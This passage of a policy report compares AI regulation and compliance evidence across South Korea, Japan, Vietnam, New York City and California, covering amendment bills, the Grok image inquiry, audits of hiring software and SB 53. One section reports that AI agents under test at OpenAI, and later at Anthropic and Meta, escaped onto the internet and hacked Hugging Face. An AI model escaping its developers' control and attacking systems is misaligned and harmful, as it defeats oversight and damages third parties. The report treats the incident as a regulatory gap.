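The amendments that took effect on 21 July did not come from this review. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the Assembly had passed them on 30 December 2025, three weeks before the act applied. The amendments encourage public bodies to buy AI products and require the government to listen to people who have difficulty using AI. The draft decree added job seekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small companies outside the capital region to that group. These changes do not alter companies' safety duties.

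### Proposals to tighten and to loosen

Members of the Assembly filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes eight of them. In September, twelve members proposed a separate act on AI in public services, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). The business federation announced its 19 requests to MSIT in October. The table sorts the bills and the main requests by their effect on safety provisions.

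| Proposal | From | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The state may designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety | Bill | Tightens |
| Companies must limit what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Bill | Tightens |
| AI that assigns work or manages staff counts as high-impact | Bill | Tightens |
| Public bodies must check security before using AI | Bill | Tightens, for public bodies |
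| People may demand an explanation and review of AI decisions in public services | Separate bill | Tightens, for public bodies |
| Government policy treats children and teenagers as a vulnerable group | Bill | Tightens slightly |
| No label for simple editing with AI | Bill | Loosens |
| Lighter rules for in-house AI that isn't high-impact | Federation | Loosens |
| A narrower definition of generative AI | Federation | Loosens |
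| Suppliers of high-impact AI needn't publish their safety measures, but developers must give them to companies that use their AI | Federation | Loosens towards the public; tightens between companies |
| Developers add machine-readable labels, and service companies add visible ones | Bill | Divides the duty |
| Companies may train AI on data that isn't personal | Bill | None directly |

Some of the loosening is sensible. The act defines generative AI so broadly that software that only produces a score or a probability might need a label, according to the federation. The bill on simple editing is harder to judge. Few people would miss a label on a photograph whose colours AI had corrected. But the bill also covers generated backgrounds, which can make a real person appear to be somewhere they have never been.

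The federation's proposal on in-house AI would not help Kang's lender if the loan score counts as high-impact. Its proposal on published safety measures would help a hospital that wants to know how a diagnostic system works, since developers now only have to try to supply that information. But the patient would lose access to the public version. The federation argues that companies can publish little of it anyway because so much of the content is secret.

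Most of the bills would tighten the act, but few bills of any kind become law. In about 29 months, members had filed 477 bills that mention AI, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a framework for AI legislation. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, except on defence and national security. They should clarify companies' existing duties rather than add more. They should legislate quickly if misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law can't handle.

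This favours the federation on most points. It also suits deepfakes, which people can see, better than the rare and severe failures that Article 32 is meant to prevent. If the government waits for proof of such a danger, it may not get any until an accident happens.

### A second Korean law on AI

The strictest proposal comes from a different regulator, the government's media and communications commission. On 30 November a research group working for the commission outlined a law to protect users of AI services, as iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) reports. AI companion services could not be designed to make users emotionally dependent, and would have to respond when a user seemed suicidal. An AI agent would have to ask before doing anything important, keep a record and stop at once when told to. If it acted without the user's confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume the company was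 negligent.

The outline also links fines to a company's turnover, which would make them far more serious for a large developer than the AI Basic Act's maximum of about $20,000. Human oversight would become a function the user controls, as the 2020 ethics standards recommended, instead of a person the company appoints.

Companies objected to the overlap with existing law. A lawyer for Wrtn, a Korean AI company that would be regulated, proposed that the industry run voluntary rules first and that legislators then decide which parts need a statute. This fits Abbott and Snidal's description of voluntary rules as a way station to law. Wrtn is already helping an industry body write voluntary guidelines for character chatbots, covering age checks, crisis response and excessive dependence. Maxwell and colleagues would see this as an attempt to prevent a law, and both explanations may be true. Under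 the research group's own plan, the statute would set the duties, and government-approved industry codes would set out the technical means of meeting them.

### Japan and the Grok images

The Cabinet Office working group's complaint about uncooperative companies shows that Japan's government has used Article 16 of its AI Promotion Act at least to ask questions. The year's best-known inquiry concerned xAI's model Grok, which people were using on the social network X in early January 2026 to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images.

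On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI policy, said the government had asked X to improve its safeguards and would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing changed. Article 16 fits this case well, but it gave Onoda no power to order X to make changes or to fine it.

X had already announced changes by then. It first limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop the account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images where the images were illegal.

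Foreign pressure explains the timing better than Japanese guidance does. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. These authorities could cut off the service or impose serious penalties. Japanese officials may have contacted X before Onoda spoke in public, so their request could have contributed. A change that X made only in Japan, or before other governments acted, would be better evidence that the request had influence.

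X also blocked some images only where they were illegal. Japan's AI Promotion Act bans no images, so it gave X no reason to block them in Japan, though other Japanese laws, such as those on defamation and child sexual abuse material, may have.

The working group did not say which companies had refused to cooperate, so its complaint is not evidence about X in particular.

### Vietnam's missing figures

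Vietnam has not published how many classification notices providers have filed, and there is no public record of a sanction under its AI Law. It is too early to read much into either, because in early December the notice portal had been open for just over three months and the deadlines for systems already in use were still months away. The law also still lacked a clear scale of fines.

A count of notices would be hard to interpret even if the ministry published one. Only providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems have to file, so a provider that wrongly classifies its chatbot as low-risk is left out of the count, just like a provider with no chatbot. To find misclassified systems, officials would have to check which AI services already on the market are missing from the portal.

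## Studies that counted compliance with AI rules

There is no public count of how many companies comply with the AI statutes in South Korea, Japan or Vietnam. The best counts come from the United States, where researchers have scored companies on their promises to the White House, New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and California has turned some promises about the most advanced AI into law. Several of the same companies sell AI in Asia, so the results for them apply fairly well there. The New York results need more caution, because American employers probably have more reason than Asian ones to fear lawsuits over what they publish.

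### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), mark AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

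Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

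The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure is possible, because even if the other five companies had each met two of the three indicators, the average would be 20.8 per cent. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4 per cent. This is surprising because companies that offer such rewards normally want people to know about them.

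A company can easily meet a vague promise, as the indicators on sharing information show. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a government institute test their models.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The study also has no measurements from before 2023. The companies that signed first scored much higher than those that signed two months later (69.0 against 44.6 per cent), and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted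 the commitments better. If so, the promises may have changed companies' practices very little.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

One of the 2024 Seoul commitments is much easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit, and 12 companies with published policies.

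In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others had done part of what they promised. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices. Naver, the other Korean company that signed at the summit, had published a policy.

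Many months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had kept a promise that required only a document. The tally can't show whether those 12 follow their frameworks. It also can't cover the promise to hold back models that are too risky, because outsiders can't count the dangerous models a company decided not to build.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the software.

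The audit compares how often the software favours different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using software with a ratio of 0.5, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

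For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs, and each spent up to 30 minutes on an employer. They checked 391 employers chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
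|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample favours professional jobs, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. The figures also date from an early period when employers were still finding auditors.

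### Why nobody could call it non-compliance

A much bigger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to post anything, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its software and doesn't have to report that judgement. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

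The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the employers used covered software, but 9 per cent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, doesn't use such software, or decided the law doesn't apply. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

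Some employers had a good reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients with covered software had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits probably make the tools on the market look less biased than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8, though some auditors thought that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, would fall below that threshold.

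Gerchick and colleagues ran a larger search, which took hundreds of hours and continued until November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. It is again unknown how many of the companies the law applies to. More than 98 per cent of them use software to track job applications, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

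They also found that many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the results substantially. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and 20 of 60 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. The employer could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.9, which leaves out the 60 unrecorded applicants. But if those applicants were 30 men and 30 women, and all 20 who advanced were men, the true figures would be 70 of 130 men and 45 of 130 women, a ratio of 0.64.

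The AI laws in South Korea and Vietnam have the same weakness, because suppliers classify their own systems and human review can exempt a system. If students searched Korean websites for the names of the people overseeing high-impact AI, they couldn't tell a supplier that ignored the law from one that had classified its system as exempt. The Korean act has one advantage over New York's, which is that it puts the main duties on suppliers. Suppliers of hiring software are far fewer than employers, so the ministry could list them and ask each one how it had classified its product.

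### What the Comptroller found in the same documents

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies that had posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

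The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had mostly not used its own formal procedure for reviewing audits, or consulted the city's technology office. It had accepted companies as compliant if an audit existed, much as legal endogeneity would predict.

The comparison is unusually good evidence because both sets of officials checked the same companies under the same law. But the companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the result doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, which may well include the worst offenders. The 17 findings are also potential violations, which the city hasn't fully investigated.

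The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection testified that it received few complaints about the law and would take an "education-first" approach. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since applicants rarely know whether software rejected them. Applicants who suspected it would still have struggled to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

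Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller concluded the department could look for violations itself and rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits and demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to research why it received so few. Employers that never post an audit may therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

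### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the American law closest to South Korea's rules on high-performance AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Several of the companies it covers had already made similar promises in Seoul.

| Subject | Promise in Seoul | Duty under SB 53 |
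|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Limit on risk | Name an intolerable level and don't deploy a model above it | No level at which the law itself requires a company to stop |
| Use inside the company | Assess risks before and, as appropriate, during training | Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments |
| Incidents | No report to a government | Report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days |
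| Whistleblowers | None | Legal protection |

The act sets no particular standard for what companies disclose, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In principle, a company could report that it does little to manage them.

But the text that the California Legislature passed also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk was voluntary in Seoul, but a company that wrote it into its framework could now face a penalty in California for breaking it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is about 50 times South Korea's maximum fine.

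Holding companies to their own published frameworks is a clever way to turn soft law into binding law, because the legislature doesn't have to decide how safe a model should be. But the more exact a company's framework is, the easier it is for the state to prove a breach, so companies have a reason to make the next version vaguer. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 would show whether they have done so. Counting frameworks would show much less, since many of the leading developers had published one before the law required it.

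### The incident that the law didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the attack didn't meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, as Pho wrote in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and those didn't trigger the law either.

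OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. OpenAI may have learned from the hack, but it was also rewriting its own safety rules by then, and a stricter law would make its competitors pay for similar precautions.

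The state has used older laws instead. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The attorney general sued in November, and the first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

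If that is right, a deadline for reporting incidents would have made little difference at first, because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't noticed. A duty to monitor models during testing might have helped more. This matters for Japan's proposed bill because the limit Google requested on incident reports would probably exclude an escape like this one.

The number of incident reports that companies have filed under California's SB 53 is not public. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators and the governor receive may leave out trade secrets. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing reports on them in 2027. Researchers in South Korea will similarly depend on what the ministry chooses to release.

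### Company disclosure from year to year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by academic researchers, measures how much AI developers disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover subjects such as training data, computation, safety tests and how people use the model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

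IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two.

The drop in the average probably overstates the change. In 2025 the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The new companies can't explain the whole drop, because the six companies whose scores fell lost an average of 15.5 points. The new indicators might explain more of it. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

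A company that stops disclosing something it used to disclose is better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, even though its overall score was among the highest.

Training computation was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. That figure is the starting point for deciding which models South Korea's rules on high-performance AI cover, so outsiders will often have to rely on estimates. Companies said more about their safety tests, but usually not enough for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which can make a model look better than it is.

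Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but companies that are already more open may be more willing to sign codes. The scores predate SB 53, so the next edition could show whether disclosure improved at the companies the law covers.

### Publishing compared with changing a system

Companies will probably publish a document more readily than change a system. The counts allow a rough test of this.

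| Duty | Type | Binding | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do (White House) | Publish | No | 16 of 16 companies |
| Report unsuitable uses (White House) | Publish | No | 15 of 16 companies |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Publish | No | 12 of 20 companies |
| Post a bias audit (New York) | Publish | Yes | 18 of 391 employers, an unknown number of which had to |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images (White House) | Change | No | Average of 83.9% at the eight companies that make them |
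| Red-team for every risk listed (White House) | Change | No | 2 of 16 companies |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats (White House) | Change | No | 1 of 16 companies |

The White House figures mostly fit the idea, but Wang and colleagues' method makes that result more likely. Publishing a report is enough to show that it exists, but a programme to detect insider threats counts only if the company describes it publicly. Some of the 15 companies that scored zero on insider threats may have such a programme.

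Marking AI content is an exception, since it changes the product and still scored very well. Outsiders can check for the marks, and six of the eight companies help run the organisation that sets an industry standard for them. New York is an exception in the other direction, because some employers had the software tested, which was the expensive part, and then refused to post the results. Another employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City, which changed its conduct but left no document to count.

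Companies sometimes strongly resist disclosure requirements. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law would destroy trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A report on what a model can do, by contrast, also serves as advertising.

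So how much a disclosure burdens the company, and whether outsiders can notice if it is missing, seem to predict compliance better than whether the company must publish something or change something. In South Korea, most companies will probably give notice that a product uses AI, because doing so is almost no burden. Publishing the safety measures for high-impact AI could reveal secrets or weaknesses, and the Federation of Korean Industries has already asked the government to drop that duty.

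### Checking compared with a binding rule

The evidence suggests that outside checking matters more than whether a rule is binding, but it is incomplete. New York's law was binding, yet the city found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17. In the loot-box counts, games in the Netherlands, where a binding consumer law was little enforced, disclosed odds less often than games in Britain, which had a voluntary code. The British code was more specific, which may explain part of the difference.

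The person checking also needs some independence and power. New York requires an outside auditor, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Comptroller questioned some auditors' independence. The transparency index's researchers are independent and publish every company's score, but they can't punish anyone, and several large companies disclosed less in 2025 than a year earlier. Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation would predict both results, since neither the auditors nor the researchers could threaten a company with anything worse than a bad audit or a low score.

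None of these studies compares companies that an agency inspected with similar companies it didn't inspect. The Comptroller's review shows that better checking finds more violations, but not that companies behave better afterwards. Once its grace period ends, South Korea could test whether inspections improve companies' behavior. The ministry won't be able to inspect every supplier at once, so it could choose the first ones at random and compare them a year later with those it hadn't yet inspected. To avoid repeating New York's mistake, it would have to include suppliers that say their systems aren't high-impact.
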